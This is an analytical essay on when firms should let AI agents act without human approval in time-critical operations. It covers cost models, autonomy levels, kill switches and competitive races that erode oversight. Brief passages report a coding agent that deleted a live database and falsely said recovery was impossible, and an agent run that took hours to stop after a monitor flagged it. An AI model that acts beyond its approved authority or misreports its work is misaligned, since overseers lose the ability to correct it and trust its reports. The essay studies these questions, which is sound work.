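# Speed as a reason to deploy autonomous AI in revenue-critical and uptime-critical operations

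## What response time, autonomy and oversight mean in critical operations

In some kinds of work, delay costs money almost at once. A trading firm that reacts late loses the trade, an online shop with a broken checkout loses the sale, and a cloud provider's customers have to wait while it repairs a fault. These organisations have long used software to react faster than people can. More recently they have begun to use AI agents, systems that pursue a goal by choosing and using tools over several steps. An agent may have a fix ready before the responsible engineer is awake, which gives the organisation a reason to let it act without approval, even though the fix may be wrong and an engineer might catch the mistake.

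### One failure, told twice

Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, a survey of AI in the running of online services, describe a new version of a payment service that never clears old data out of memory. Memory fills up, payments slow down, the checkout page retries every slow payment, and the retries add traffic that slows everything further. Suppose this happens to an online shop at three in the morning. (The clock times below are invented.)

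Monitoring software raises an alert at 03:02. An agent reads the logs, compares versions of the payment service and by 03:05 has traced the problem to the new release. The fix is a rollback to the previous version. The agent needs permission for that, so it pages the on-call engineer, who wakes up, logs in, reads the agent's explanation and approves at 03:17. The rollback takes three minutes, and customers can pay again at 03:20.

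If the agent instead has standing permission to roll back a release, everything is the same until 03:05, when the agent starts the rollback at once. Customers can pay again at 03:08.

Response time, the time from an event to the action that answers it, has four parts in this story:

response time = detection + diagnosis + approval + execution

The first version takes 2 + 3 + 12 + 3 = 20 minutes and the second takes 2 + 3 + 0 + 3 = 8. *AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues), a paper on how Google runs its own services, divides the work in much the same way, into monitoring, investigation, approval and actuation. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data & AI Pipelines* (Eshun, Murage and colleagues, 2026) divides it into eight stages: detect, triage, diagnose, plan, approve, remediate, verify and learn. Triage and planning fit under diagnosis, and verification fits under execution because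 a service should not count as recovered until it has been checked. Learning happens after recovery, so it is not part of the response time.

Approval is the hardest of the four parts to measure. If the pager had gone off with the alert at 03:02, the engineer would have been waking up while the agent worked, and might have approved at 03:14, nine minutes after the diagnosis instead of twelve. An approval gate (a point at which the system must wait for a person to permit an action) adds only the time between a remedy being ready and someone permitting it. Without an agent, the engineer has to get up anyway to find the cause, so the gate adds almost no time. Waiting for a person becomes the largest of the four parts only once software has made the others quick.

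Waiting for human approval often isn't the largest part of response time. In the Google Cloud outage of June 2025, engineers began triage within two minutes and found the cause within ten, according to Google's incident report as quoted in TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage*. They had a switch to disable the faulty path ready at about 25 minutes and finished rolling it out within 40. The timeline doesn't list approval separately. Even if engineers had spent all 15 minutes between finding the cause and readying the switch waiting for permission, which is unlikely, removing that wait would still have left about 25 minutes of outage.

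Response time also needs a defined start and end. O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale* puts the start of detection at the moment customers first feel the problem, even if monitoring missed it, so a team that counts from its first alert understates the time. MTTR can mean the average time until service is back or the average time until engineers have fixed the underlying fault. For downtime, time to recovery runs from the start of the failure until service is restored. Davidovič used simulations in *Incident Metrics in SRE* to show that averages of this time are a poor basis for decisions or for spotting trends.

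### What a minute of waiting uses up

An operation is revenue-critical if delay loses sales or trades, as when a trading firm has an out-of-date price on an exchange or a retailer's prices or checkout go wrong during a sale. An operation is uptime-critical if delay prolongs an outage of a service that other people depend on. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) describes a Microsoft outage in November 2026 that lasted more than 24 hours and hit police departments, schools and governments. In October 2026, a power failure at a Google data centre in London disrupted banks, courts and hospitals. Google Cloud (2026) put the time to resolve the main impact at 6 hours and 8 minutes. The London failure involved an underground cable, which autonomous software cannot repair. Some operations, such as the retailer's checkout, are both revenue-critical and uptime-critical.

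Operators of uptime-critical services usually set a target for availability, the share of time the service works. A target of 99.99% allows about 52.6 minutes of downtime a year, according to Google's *Availability Table*. A 12-minute wait for approval during an outage uses about 23% of that allowance. Four such waits use 91% and leave under five minutes for all the year's detection, diagnosis and repair. A service can have six 8-minute failures a year and stay within its target, but only two if a 12-minute wait extends each one to 20 minutes.

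How much of a year's allowed downtime a twelve-minute wait uses depends heavily on the availability target. At 99.9%, which allows 8.76 hours a year, it uses a little over 2%. At 99.999%, which allows 5.26 minutes, a single wait uses more than twice the year's allowance, so a service with that target can't depend on waking someone to recover from a full outage. Twelve minutes is a plausible guess. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas (2026), in *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages*, write that engineers on Google's core infrastructure typically have five minutes to acknowledge a page, before they have assessed the problem.

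Google engineers work through a fuller budget in *The Calculus of Service Availability*. Their example service has a 99.99% target, which allows about 53 minutes of downtime a year. They allot 26 of those minutes to failures in five other services it relies on, leaving 27. They expect one total outage a year and three that each affect a fifth of the service. Counting each partial outage as a fifth of a full one gives 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6 full outages, so each can last about 17 minutes (27 / 1.6). They allow two minutes for detection, five for the engineer on call to start work and ten for the remedy. At 20 minutes, the first version of the shop example would exceed this limit, while the second would fall well within it.

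The same article warns that an operator who has to bring in a human to switch over to a backup has probably already exceeded the allowed downtime. This slightly overstates what its own example shows, since a person who acts quickly could make the switch within the 17 minutes. The warning fits tighter downtime targets better.

The article also treats faster recovery as one of three ways to meet a target. The others are to have fewer outages and to confine each one to fewer users, and both show up in the arithmetic. A 12-minute wait during an outage that reaches a fifth of users counts as 2.4 minutes, under 5% of the allowance. As for frequency, the article defines availability as

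availability = MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR)

where MTTF is the mean time to failure, MTTR here is the mean time until normal service resumes, and only the ratio of the two matters. If an agent halves the time to recover but its own mistakes make failures twice as frequent, availability ends up exactly where it began.

### In the loop, on the loop, and neither

A human is in the loop when a person must approve each action before it happens. The engineer who approved the rollback at 03:17 was in the loop. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas give another example, a simulated outage in which an agent proposes restarting a service and an engineer reads the plan and authorises it. They call this arrangement important "at the moment" and expect it to change as Google gains confidence in its agents.

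A human is on the loop when a system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Google has built a "red button" that lets engineers pause all its agents' ongoing actions, block new ones, or revoke the whole fleet's permission to act without approval.

With no human involvement, the system acts and people learn of it later, if at all. Eshun and colleagues give the example of a data-processing task that hangs after its machine disappears. The agent finds three identical past incidents and restarts the task under a standing permission that allows up to five restarts a day. A person's only role is to read a message afterwards.

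An engineer who is formally on the loop may have no real involvement. In the second version of the example, the agent takes three minutes to go from diagnosis to restored service. An engineer can meet a five-minute target for acknowledging the page and still find the rollback finished, with no chance to stop it. Watching counts as oversight only if the person has time to notice the action, understand it and stop it before it finishes.

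### Five levels of authority

The terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" describe a person's role at the moment a system acts. Zhao and colleagues define five levels for what a system may do at all, and they audited 22 existing systems against this scale. A system's level depends on the strongest action it takes without a new human decision, not on the model's size or fluency.

| Level | What the system may do | What the person must do | In the checkout failure |
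|---|---|---|---|
| L0, offline analytic | Score, classify or rank data it receives | Interpret the result and act | Ranks the payment service as the likeliest culprit |
| L1, copilot | Retrieve, summarise, explain and recommend | Choose the evidence and carry out the action | Suggests a rollback; the engineer investigates and performs it |
| L2, read-only investigator | Query data repeatedly, choosing its own next question | Approve the conclusions and every change | Traces the fault to the release by itself, changes nothing |
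| L3, supervised operator | Prepare or carry out a limited action after explicit approval | Authorise that action | Rolls back at 03:17, once the engineer agrees |
| L4, bounded closed loop | Detect, investigate and carry out pre-approved, reversible actions | Set the policy and review exceptions | Rolls back at 03:05 |

Up to L2, a person has to make the change, which adds human time throughout the response. At L3 the person only has to approve it, and at L4 individual incidents don't wait for a person. The argument from speed for autonomous action is mostly about removing that approval. At L4, people still decide in advance, in writing, which actions the agent may take, on which systems and how often. The survey calls for safeguards around this bounded authority: trying a change on a small part of the service first, checking that the service has recovered, and having a kill switch.

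Google also numbers its levels from L0 to L4, but they don't match the survey's. On Google's scale, a person approves every plan at L2, and at L3 the system carries out bounded actions without approval, so Google's L3 is roughly the survey's L4. Google's L4 systems manage a whole incident, including unfamiliar ones, and change strategy as they go. The survey has no equivalent level. If a company announces an "L3" system without naming the scale, it can therefore mean one that needs human approval or one that doesn't. From here on, L0 to L4 refer to the survey's levels unless another scale is named.

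One system can also operate at two levels of autonomy. Google's AI Operator, an agent that is the first to respond to alerts, needs a person's approval for critical operations but handles minor incidents alone. If its safety software detects unusual risk, the software sends even a normally automatic action to a human. The agent therefore still waits for a person where a minute of outage is likely to cost the most, presumably because a wrong action would also cost the most there.

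### Fixed rules and agents

This speed doesn't require AI. Conventional automation follows rules written in advance, such as rolling back a release if payments slow down within half an hour of it. That rule would have been faster than the agent in the shop, because it skips the diagnosis. *The Calculus of Service Availability* recommends this kind of automatic rollback once a team trusts its monitoring.

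An agent chooses its own steps. Zhao and colleagues distinguish agents from fixed pipelines by what happens when the evidence is insufficient. A fixed pipeline follows the same path for every incident, whereas an agent can choose a new measurement, look again, or stop and hand over to a person. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) emphasizes that agents plan and adapt over long sequences of actions with only limited or intermittent human oversight. In the shop, this flexibility matters if the release was a coincidence and the real cause is a failure at the bank that processes the cards. The rule would roll back a healthy release and leave the checkout broken, while an agent has a chance of noticing that the cause lies elsewhere.

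Flexibility makes AI systems less predictable. Malesevic and Heiser, in *AI in SRE*, a shorter article on Google's programme, call today's AI-based systems "not always deterministic", meaning that the same situation need not produce the same action twice. Gardhouse and colleagues recall an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, and Claude repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes for less than they cost. A one-line rule against selling below cost would have prevented this. But rules fail when following them exactly produces a result their authors didn't intend. In February 2026 a clean-up job at the network company Cloudflare treated an empty value as an instruction to remove everything, and some customers lost their connections in an outage that lasted six hours.

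Agents are also slower than rules. Google gives the agents that gather background on a new alert about two minutes, which is fast compared with an engineer but far too slow when fractions of a second matter. Malesevic and Heiser conclude that rules should still handle the tasks they already handle well, as do Eshun and colleagues, who send an incident to an agent only when no rule fits. The time an agent saves therefore depends heavily on whether the alternative is an engineer who has to be woken or a short script.

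### Faster, or faster than someone else

The value of the twelve minutes the shop saved is absolute, meaning it doesn't depend on whether other shops have bought agents too. If each minute of failed checkout costs the shop c, the shop saved 12c. Each further minute saved is worth about as much as the one before.

In trading, much of the value of speed comes from being faster than rivals. A contest that rewards relative speed rather than absolute speed is a speed race. Suppose news makes a price on an exchange out of date, and two firms see it. Only the faster firm gets the trade. If one firm needs 10 milliseconds, the other gains nothing by cutting its time from 12 to 11, but wins the trade by cutting it to 9. If both firms then halve their times, the same firm still wins, and both have paid for the improvement.

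The distinction changes the effect of requiring human approval. Where a faster response is valuable regardless of how fast rivals are, each minute of waiting causes a loss that a firm can weigh against the mistakes the approver catches. In a race over milliseconds, no person can approve a single trade in time, so people can only set limits beforehand or stop the system afterwards. Many operations mix the two. A retailer that corrects a wrong price stops a loss whatever its competitors do, but one that cuts a price to win customers gains most if it moves before competitors respond. A security team is racing the intruder, so whether a ten-minute defence is fast enough depends on how long the intruder needs.

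## When removing human approval pays for a single organisation

An approval gate delays every action and helps only when the approver stops a wrong one. An organisation that doesn't need to outpace a rival can decide whether to keep the gate by comparing the losses caused by delays with the losses the approver prevents.

### The rule, with an example

Let c be the loss per minute of delay and h the number of minutes that approval adds. The gate then costs c × h each time an agent proposes an action. Let p be the chance that the action is wrong, and D the damage a wrong action does if it goes ahead, including any extra downtime. Without a gate, the organisation should expect to lose p × D per action. An approver with a catch rate of v stops that share of the wrong actions, which cuts the expected loss from mistakes to (1 − v) × p × D. The gate is worth keeping if this reduction is larger than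 the cost of the delay:

v × p × D > c × h

Suppose an outage costs a hypothetical online shop $5,000 a minute and human approval adds 12 minutes, so the delay costs $60,000 per action. Suppose also that 4% of the agent's proposals are wrong and the approver catches half of those. If a wrong action does $2 million of damage, approval prevents an average of 0.5 × 0.04 × $2 million = $40,000 of damage per action, so the shop is better off without it. If a wrong action does $20 million of damage, approval prevents an average of $400,000 per action and the shop should keep it. The break-even point is $3 million of damage per wrong action.

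The answer depends on the approver as much as on the agent:

| Catch rate (v) | Gate saves if D = $2 million | Gate saves if D = $20 million | Damage at which a $60,000 delay breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $72,000 | $720,000 | $1.7 million |
| 50% | $40,000 | $400,000 | $3 million |
| 25% | $20,000 | $200,000 | $6 million |
| 10% | $8,000 | $80,000 | $15 million |
| 5% | $4,000 | $40,000 | $30 million |

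With $20 million at stake, waiting for approval is worthwhile even if the approver catches only one mistake in ten. But mistakes would still cost the shop an average of $720,000 per action, so it probably shouldn't be using the agent for this job at all. The rule doesn't address that choice because it only compares having an approval gate with not having one.

Comparisons like this predate AI agents. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, gave an expected-value test for whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The test uses each one's miss and false-alarm rates, the frequency of failures, and the costs of right and wrong decisions. The approval-gate rule leaves out the cost of staff and one kind of false alarm, in which an approver wrongly refuses a good action. If the shop's approver refuses 2% of good actions and each refusal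 prolongs the outage by 20 minutes, the gate costs another $1,920 per action, which is too little to matter much. If the approver refuses a quarter of them, the added cost is $24,000 per action, which is significant.

*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) analyses a similar choice for a robot that can either act on its own diagnosis of a failure or ask a person first. The person is right 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% and wrong 5%. If the robot's diagnoses are right 40% of the time, it should ask, because the expected penalty is 5.4 units for asking and 7.0 for acting. At 80% accuracy it should act, because the penalties are 4.8 and 3.0. Acting becomes the better choice above about 59% accuracy. Doubling the penalty for the question itself lowers that threshold to 24%, with no change in how accurate the robot or the person is.

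### Approvers with too many requests

The rule treats h and v as fixed, but both change with the approver's workload. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models a person who is only sometimes available, so the expected cost of asking includes the expected wait. Because requests queue, the wait grows faster than the workload. Suppose one approver takes five minutes per request on average and requests arrive at random. The average time to an answer, by the standard formula for a single queue, is 10 minutes at six requests an hour, 30 minutes at ten, and an hour at eleven.

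*Queue & AI* (2026) uses a queueing model to show that AI can reduce the human time each task needs and still lengthen the average wait. In that model, a reviewer short of attention does best by checking fewer outputs and checking even the risky ones less thoroughly. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that frequent or hurried approval requests can make reviews worse. So h rises while v falls, and the inequality increasingly favours removing the gate. Concluding that approval is useless may be a mistake, though, because the organisation could instead send the approver fewer requests.

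### The bottleneck argument

Another argument for removing approval is that it takes up a larger share of the total time as the machine work gets faster. In a job with 48 minutes of machine work and 12 minutes of approval, approval takes 20% of the time. If the machine work becomes ten times faster, it takes 4.8 minutes, and approval takes about 71% of the new total of 16.8 minutes.

This is an application of Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl's work of 1967 on parallel computers inspired. If a stage takes a fraction f of the original time and becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes

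1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

times faster. Here f is 0.8 and s is 10, so the job speeds up about 3.6 times instead of ten. However fast the machine work gets, the job can't become more than five times faster while the approval stays. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) gives an example from chip design in which speeding up one stage 20 times makes the whole process only 1.235 times faster. It adds that real work is rarely a simple sequence. If an agent finishes early and its output then waits for a review at a fixed hour, a faster agent saves no time at all.

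*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, applies the bottleneck argument to AI companies that hand their own research over to agents. It covers AI research, not the running of services. The paper argues that once agents do most of the work, the steps still left to people slow everything down, so each further step handed over yields a greater speed-up than the last. It cites Anthropic's report that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. That figure doesn't mean research would go five times faster without people, since an engineer may be busy with one session while others wait.

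The argument only partly applies to operations. In the example above, removing approval while the machine work is still slow makes the job 1.25 times faster (60 minutes to 48). Removing it after the machine work has sped up makes the job 3.5 times faster (16.8 minutes to 4.8). Both changes save 12 minutes, so for a shop that loses $5,000 a minute, the approval step costs $60,000 in either case. Approval's share of the total time doesn't appear in the inequality.

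Approval's share of the time per job does matter when an organisation can start the next job as soon as the last one ends. Running around the clock, it could complete 24 jobs a day at 60 minutes each, or 30 without approval. With the faster machine, it could complete about 86, or 300 without approval. The same approval step now prevents about 214 jobs a day instead of six. Research is closer to this case than outage repair is, because there is always another experiment to run, while a shop that repairs outages faster doesn't get more of them to repair.

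Pistillo and colleagues consider the trend dangerous. They estimate that people at leading AI companies review less than 0.01% of what internal agents do, and note that a surge of warnings could overwhelm the few reviewers. At about 50 cases a week, the rate Anthropic has reported, 5,000 warnings would take nearly two years to clear. The economic pressure to remove a human step can therefore be strongest when people already see very little of what agents do.

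### When a person cannot answer in time

The inequality assumes that each minute of delay costs about the same. Sometimes waiting does little harm up to a deadline and a great deal after it. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) describes such a case, in which an engine fails while an aircraft is accelerating along the runway and the pilot must either stop or take off. The standard rule depends on a speed called V1, which varies with the aircraft's weight, the runway and other conditions. The pilot should stop if the aircraft is below V1, and otherwise take off and then make an emergency landing.

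The rule is simple, but it is hard to follow because the pilot has one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand what has happened, decide whether it justifies stopping, and begin to close the throttles. The alert may be false, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms. In an earlier paper (2000), Inagaki notes that some wrongly rejected take-offs end in overruns every year.

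Inagaki built a probability model of this decision. It allows for false alerts, pilots who misread the situation or hesitate, and different losses from wrong and late decisions. He compared the expected losses and proved, under those assumptions, that neither the pilot nor the computer should always decide. The pilot should have authority well below V1, and the computer should have it very close to V1 if the pilot may hesitate. In between, the right choice depends on the situation.

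Inagaki and two colleagues found in experiments that people decided less accurately with improved displays than when authority could pass between person and computer. Inagaki's model had shown that a pilot who is to keep authority at all times needs a display that states the decision itself, "Go" or "Abort". Cockpits instead show "Engine failure", which means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to interpret the message in about a second.

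The same reasoning applies to a security team. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an intruder will finish copying customer records in ten minutes, that the theft would cost $10 million, and that blocking one account would stop it. The gate costs almost nothing if the engineer approves the block within nine minutes, but about $10 million if approval takes 12. With p at 4% and v at 50%, a wrong block would have to do about $500 million of damage to justify the 12-minute wait, and blocking an account rarely does that much harm. The decision depends on the chance of missing the deadline, which the average approval time doesn't show.

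As a compromise, the computer can announce an action and carry it out unless a person objects within a set time. Inagaki describes such a system in combat aircraft, which warns the pilot to pull up and takes control if the pilot doesn't respond. He and two colleagues also simulated an emergency procedure for a nuclear reactor, and a time-limited veto gave the shortest expected completion time of the three arrangements they compared. For the shop, a three-minute veto would cost $15,000 per action instead of $60,000. With $2 million at stake, the veto pays if the person catches at least 19% of mistakes in those three minutes, which they can't do if they are still asleep.

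### Where the averages mislead

D is an average, so a few enormous losses can dominate it. Suppose 99% of an agent's wrong actions cost $1 million and 1% cost $500 million. The average is about $6 million, so with the shop's other numbers the gate saves about $120,000, more than its $60,000 cost. But a record of 50 wrong actions has a 60% chance of including none of the $500 million ones. An operator with such a record would put D at $1 million, conclude that the gate saves only $20,000, and remove it. The agent would have taken about 1,250 actions to make those 50 mistakes, and many teams will have fewer to learn from.

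Even a correct average may be the wrong basis for a decision if one loss could bankrupt the company. A firm that can't survive a $500 million mistake has reason to pay more to avoid it than it would save on average. Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss criteria other than expected value. One alternative, risk-constrained remediation, rules out repairs whose risk of serious harm exceeds a set limit, even if they would be quicker on average.

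Mistakes may also come in groups. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent's earlier errors help to predict its later ones. Forecasts that used the history of errors did better than those that didn't in both of its datasets, one with 270 failures among 9,017 decisions and the other from 163 coding sessions. The paper describes the analysis as exploratory, and its labels for the coding errors are provisional, but the result fits a plausible mechanism in which an agent makes a false claim and then reasons from it. In the shop example with $2 million at stake, the gate starts to pay once p passes 6%. An agent that normally errs 4% of the time could pass that level after its first mistake in an incident, in which case a person should take over.

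Copies of an agent can also repeat one mistake in many places. If an agent changes 100 servers with a 4% error rate and its errors are independent, about four servers will be bad and the other 96 can carry the load. If the errors share a cause, there is a 4% chance that all 100 fail together. The expected number of bad servers is the same, but the second case can take down the whole service. One approval before the batch adds only one delay, so it's much easier to justify than 100 separate approvals.

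An organisation could replace the human approver with another AI system, which would make h almost zero, so even a low catch rate would be worth having. But *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) points out that an agent and its checker may have similar designs and therefore make the same mistakes. The relevant catch rate is the one for this particular agent's errors, which may be well below the checker's score on a general test.

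Whether an organisation can undo an action affects D more than almost anything else. If the shop can notice and reverse a bad rollback within six minutes, the damage is about $30,000 and the gate saves only $600. If the agent deletes the only copy of the order records, how quickly the shop notices makes no difference. Gardhouse and colleagues note that a rollback needs a defined safe state to return to, and that a kill switch needs someone to foresee what should trigger it. Stopping an agent can also take longer than expected. In an OpenAI incident that Pistillo and colleagues describe, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but stopping the run took another two and a half hours.

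All of this assumes that the organisation knows p. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a book with a similar model of when to review an agent's actions, lists quantities that nobody has measured for agents in production, including the harm per unreviewed action and the rate at which errors spread. A team can still work out how much evidence it would need, and it needs more when a mistake would cost more. With $20 million at stake, the shop should remove the gate only if p is below 0.6%. To be 95% confident of that, it needs about 500 actions in a row without a mistake. At ten serious incidents a year, that takes 50 years, and the supplier will have replaced the model many times by then. With $2 million at stake, about 50 actions are enough.

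Finally, the organisation may not bear all the damage. If a wrong action does $20 million of harm but customers bear $18 million of it without compensation, the company's D is only $2 million, and it removes a gate that is worth keeping once customers' losses are counted. American negligence law uses nearly the same test but includes harm to others. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, Judge Learned Hand (1947) wrote that an owner is liable for omitting a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the injury. The case concerned a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank after its attendant had been away for 21 hours. The court held that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, though Hand accepted that an attendant must sometimes go ashore.

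Customers also suffer from the delay, so counting other people's losses can favour removing the gate. If each minute of outage costs customers $30,000 on top of the shop's $5,000, a 12-minute wait costs $420,000 in total, which is more than the $400,000 the gate saves with $20 million at stake. For a payment system or a hospital's records, the public may lose more from a slow repair than the operator does.

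### Different authority for different actions

Much of the difficulty comes from treating the agent as one thing to be trusted or not. The organisation can apply the rule to each type of action instead. Here is how it might look for the shop, again with invented numbers, a catch rate of 50% and a delay that costs $60,000:

| Action | Chance it is wrong | Damage if wrong | Gate saves | Keep the gate? |
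|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart one server | 2% | $20,000 | $200 | No |
| Roll back a release | 4% | $100,000 | $2,000 | No |
| Switch to a backup that may lack recent orders | 4% | $5 million | $100,000 | Yes |
| Delete stored data to free space | 4% | $20 million | $400,000 | Yes |

Suppose that of 100 actions, 60 are restarts, 30 are rollbacks, eight are switches to the backup and two are deletions. Gating everything costs $6 million in delay and prevents about $1.7 million of damage, so a shop that has to choose one policy for the whole agent should remove the gate. Gating only the switches and deletions costs $600,000 and prevents $1.6 million, which leaves the shop $1 million better off than with no gate. The approver also reads ten requests instead of 100, which should raise the catch rate.

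Designers of agents already use versions of this idea. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do, then blocks some, allows low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule that an agent should ask for help if its chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a limit. Neither scheme accounts for the harm caused by waiting, so an urgent irreversible action goes to a person even if the person will answer too late.

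The formula in *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) adds up the cost of every decision, with a higher charge for those that go to a person and a penalty for the agent's unreviewed errors. But it has no penalty for errors that a person reviews and misses, so it effectively assumes a catch rate of 100%. For the deletions in the table, that assumption would double the gate's apparent value from $400,000 to $800,000.

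The organisation also has to identify correctly which actions need approval. *Magentic-UI* (2025), an agent system that can browse the web and write code, uses a written prompt to get a yes-or-no judgement on each action. Purchases and emails need approval, ordinary searches don't, and doubtful cases go to the person. If a language model makes that judgement, it can misjudge an action in the same way as the agent that proposed it. Yan and colleagues describe a coding agent that deleted a company's live database in 2025 and then wrongly reported that recovery was impossible. Before acting, an agent may also misjudge whether an action can be undone.

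Permission based on categories of action can also overlook the effect of repetition. Restarting every server at once causes an outage, even though restarting one is harmless. Permissions should therefore limit the number and scope of actions as well as their type, as with the limit of five restarts a day in the example from Eshun and colleagues.

Actions that are both urgent and irreversible remain difficult under any such scheme, but the organisation can sometimes lower D or h beforehand. A recent backup lowers D for a deletion, and an engineer who is already awake lowers h. A night shift that cut the shop's wait from 12 minutes to two would save $50,000 per gated action. Covering every hour of the week takes at least five people on 40-hour weeks, so the shift pays for itself only if such actions are frequent or each minute of waiting is very expensive.

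## When rivals push each other to act faster

The approval-gate rule treats the cost of a minute's delay as fixed, but when a rival wants the same trade or customer, that cost depends on how fast the rival acts. A firm that cuts its own delay makes its rival's delay more expensive. Economists have worked this out most fully for financial markets, where the delays are thousandths of a second.

### A contest for out-of-date prices

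Budish, Cramton and Shim set out the best-known model in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). It has one security and one public signal that shows the security's fair price. For example, the signal could be the price of a stock-index future in Chicago, and the security could be a fund in New York that holds the same stocks. Every trading firm sees the signal at the same time. One firm acts as market maker, posting a price at which it will buy and a slightly higher one at which it will sell. It earns the difference, called the spread, from investors who want to trade at once. The other firms wait for its prices to go out of date.

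Say the market maker is offering to sell at $100.01 when the signal jumps to $100.10, which makes the offer nine cents too cheap. The market maker sends a message to cancel it, and at the same moment every other firm sends an order to buy at the old price. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so the first to arrive decides the outcome. With ten equally fast firms, nine of the ten messages are orders to buy, so the market maker loses nine times in ten even though it has the same information as its rivals. The successful buyer's profit comes from latency arbitrage, which means trading on an old price before the firm that posted it can change it.

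The model also implies that investors cover the whole loss from out-of-date prices, although they take no part in the race. Let A be what investors pay the market maker through the spread in a year, L the yearly value of the out-of-date prices, and N the number of firms. The market maker wins only one race in N, so it earns A − L(N − 1)/N, and each of the other firms earns L/N. Firms can switch roles, so both roles must pay equally well, which requires A = L.

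Suppose, with invented numbers, that L is $10 million a year and that each of two firms can buy a faster connection for $3 million a year. If neither buys it, each earns $5 million. If only one buys it, that firm wins every race and keeps $7 million after paying for the connection, while the other earns nothing. If both buy it, they split the races and keep $2 million each. Each firm therefore does better by buying, whatever its rival does. It keeps $7 million instead of $5 million if the rival doesn't buy, and $2 million instead of nothing if the rival does. So both buy, and each ends up $3 million a year worse off than if neither had.

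Cheaper technology doesn't end the race. In the model, new firms join until their total spending on speed equals the prize. If a connection costs $1 million, ten firms compete for the $10 million, and if the price halves, 20 do. Either way, they spend a total of $10 million a year to determine who gets the trade. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) mentions a real example, a privately built $300 million link that opened in 2010. The cable, between Chicago and New York, cut the round trip from about 16 milliseconds to 13, but microwave links were soon faster.

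Budish and colleagues searched price records from 2005 to 2011 for chances to profit from speed. They compared a future on the S&P 500 share index, traded in Chicago, with the largest fund that tracks the index, traded in New York. The two prices move almost together from minute to minute, but they hardly move together over a single millisecond. One is therefore often briefly cheap relative to the other, and a fast firm can buy the cheaper one and sell the other. The median duration of these opportunities fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to seven in 2011.

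The median profit stayed at about 0.08 index points per contract, or $4 on a future worth $50 a point. There were about 800 opportunities a day on average, more when markets were volatile, and the researchers estimated their total value at roughly $75 million a year for this one pair of products. Firms had to be about 14 times faster to win the same $4, so competition raised the speed required without reducing the profit on each opportunity. The figures stop in 2011, but later message records from the London Stock Exchange show similar races in individual shares.

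### Two firms and an approval gate

The reasoning that applies to paying for a connection also applies to removing an approval gate, where the drawback is more accidents. For example, two firms might compete for $100 million of business a year, each with an agent that needs a person's approval to act. If both keep the gate, they split the business equally. If only one removes it, that firm acts sooner and takes $90 million, leaving its rival $10 million, but it should expect $15 million in losses from extra accidents. If both remove it, they split the business equally again and each bears the extra accidents. The table gives the first firm's result in millions of dollars.

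| | Rival keeps its gate | Rival removes its gate |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps its gate | 50 | 10 |
| Firm removes its gate | 90 − 15 = 75 | 50 − 15 = 35 |

Removing the gate is better in both columns. Economists call such a choice dominant because it is better whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same table, so both remove their gates and earn $35 million each, instead of the $50 million each would have earned if both had kept them.

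In terms of the approval-gate rule, the approver prevents $15 million of damage a year (v × p × D, summed over the firm's actions) and the delay costs the firm $40 million (c × h, summed the same way). Each manager has applied the rule correctly. But the two firms together don't lose the $40 million, because whatever business one loses goes to the other. A manager could therefore measure the firm's cost of waiting accurately and still not know what the gates cost the industry.

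If the firm's own expected accident cost is $45 million, the result reverses, and keeping the gate is better for the firm whatever its rival does. If the rival keeps its gate, the firm gets $50 million by keeping its own and 90 − 45 = $45 million by removing it. If the rival has removed its gate, the firm gets $10 million by keeping its own and $5 million by removing it. The better choice changes at an expected accident cost of $40 million, which equals the value of the business at stake.

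As with a single organisation, uncompensated harm to customers can lead firms to remove their gates. Suppose the accidents cost $45 million per firm and customers bear $30 million of that, so both firms remove their gates. Together they earn $70 million and customers lose $60 million, for a net gain of $10 million, compared with $100 million if both had kept their gates. Had the firms paid for all the damage, neither would have removed its gate. But full liability isn't always enough to prevent a race, since the firms in the first version bear the full $15 million and still remove their gates.

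Two firms that compete year after year might avoid this. A firm that drops its gate gains $25 million in the first year (75 − 50), but if its rival then drops its own for good, the first firm loses $15 million in every later year. Two years of those losses outweigh the gain. The threat of retaliation works only if the rival notices the change, and an outsider can't easily tell whether a person approved an action or an agent took it alone. The threat also weakens with more firms, because one newcomer without a gate can lead the rest to drop theirs.

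Competition for investors' money could remove human approval from trading even if no manager decides to drop it. In *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech he gave as a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, Hall (2024) imagines a trading system, "Val", that takes in more data than a person and adjusts prices faster. Capital moves to whoever performs best, so in any area where Val outperforms people, they run short of capital and leave the market. Hall saw this happen with trading on American employment figures. Early in his career, traders prepared several possible trades before the figures came out and rushed to place the right one. He says no sensible person now expects to make money that way.

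### Trading, prices and outages

The game describes a real business only if the prize depends on being ahead of the rival, approval takes long enough for the firm to lose the prize, and the firm's own share of the accident costs is smaller than the prize.

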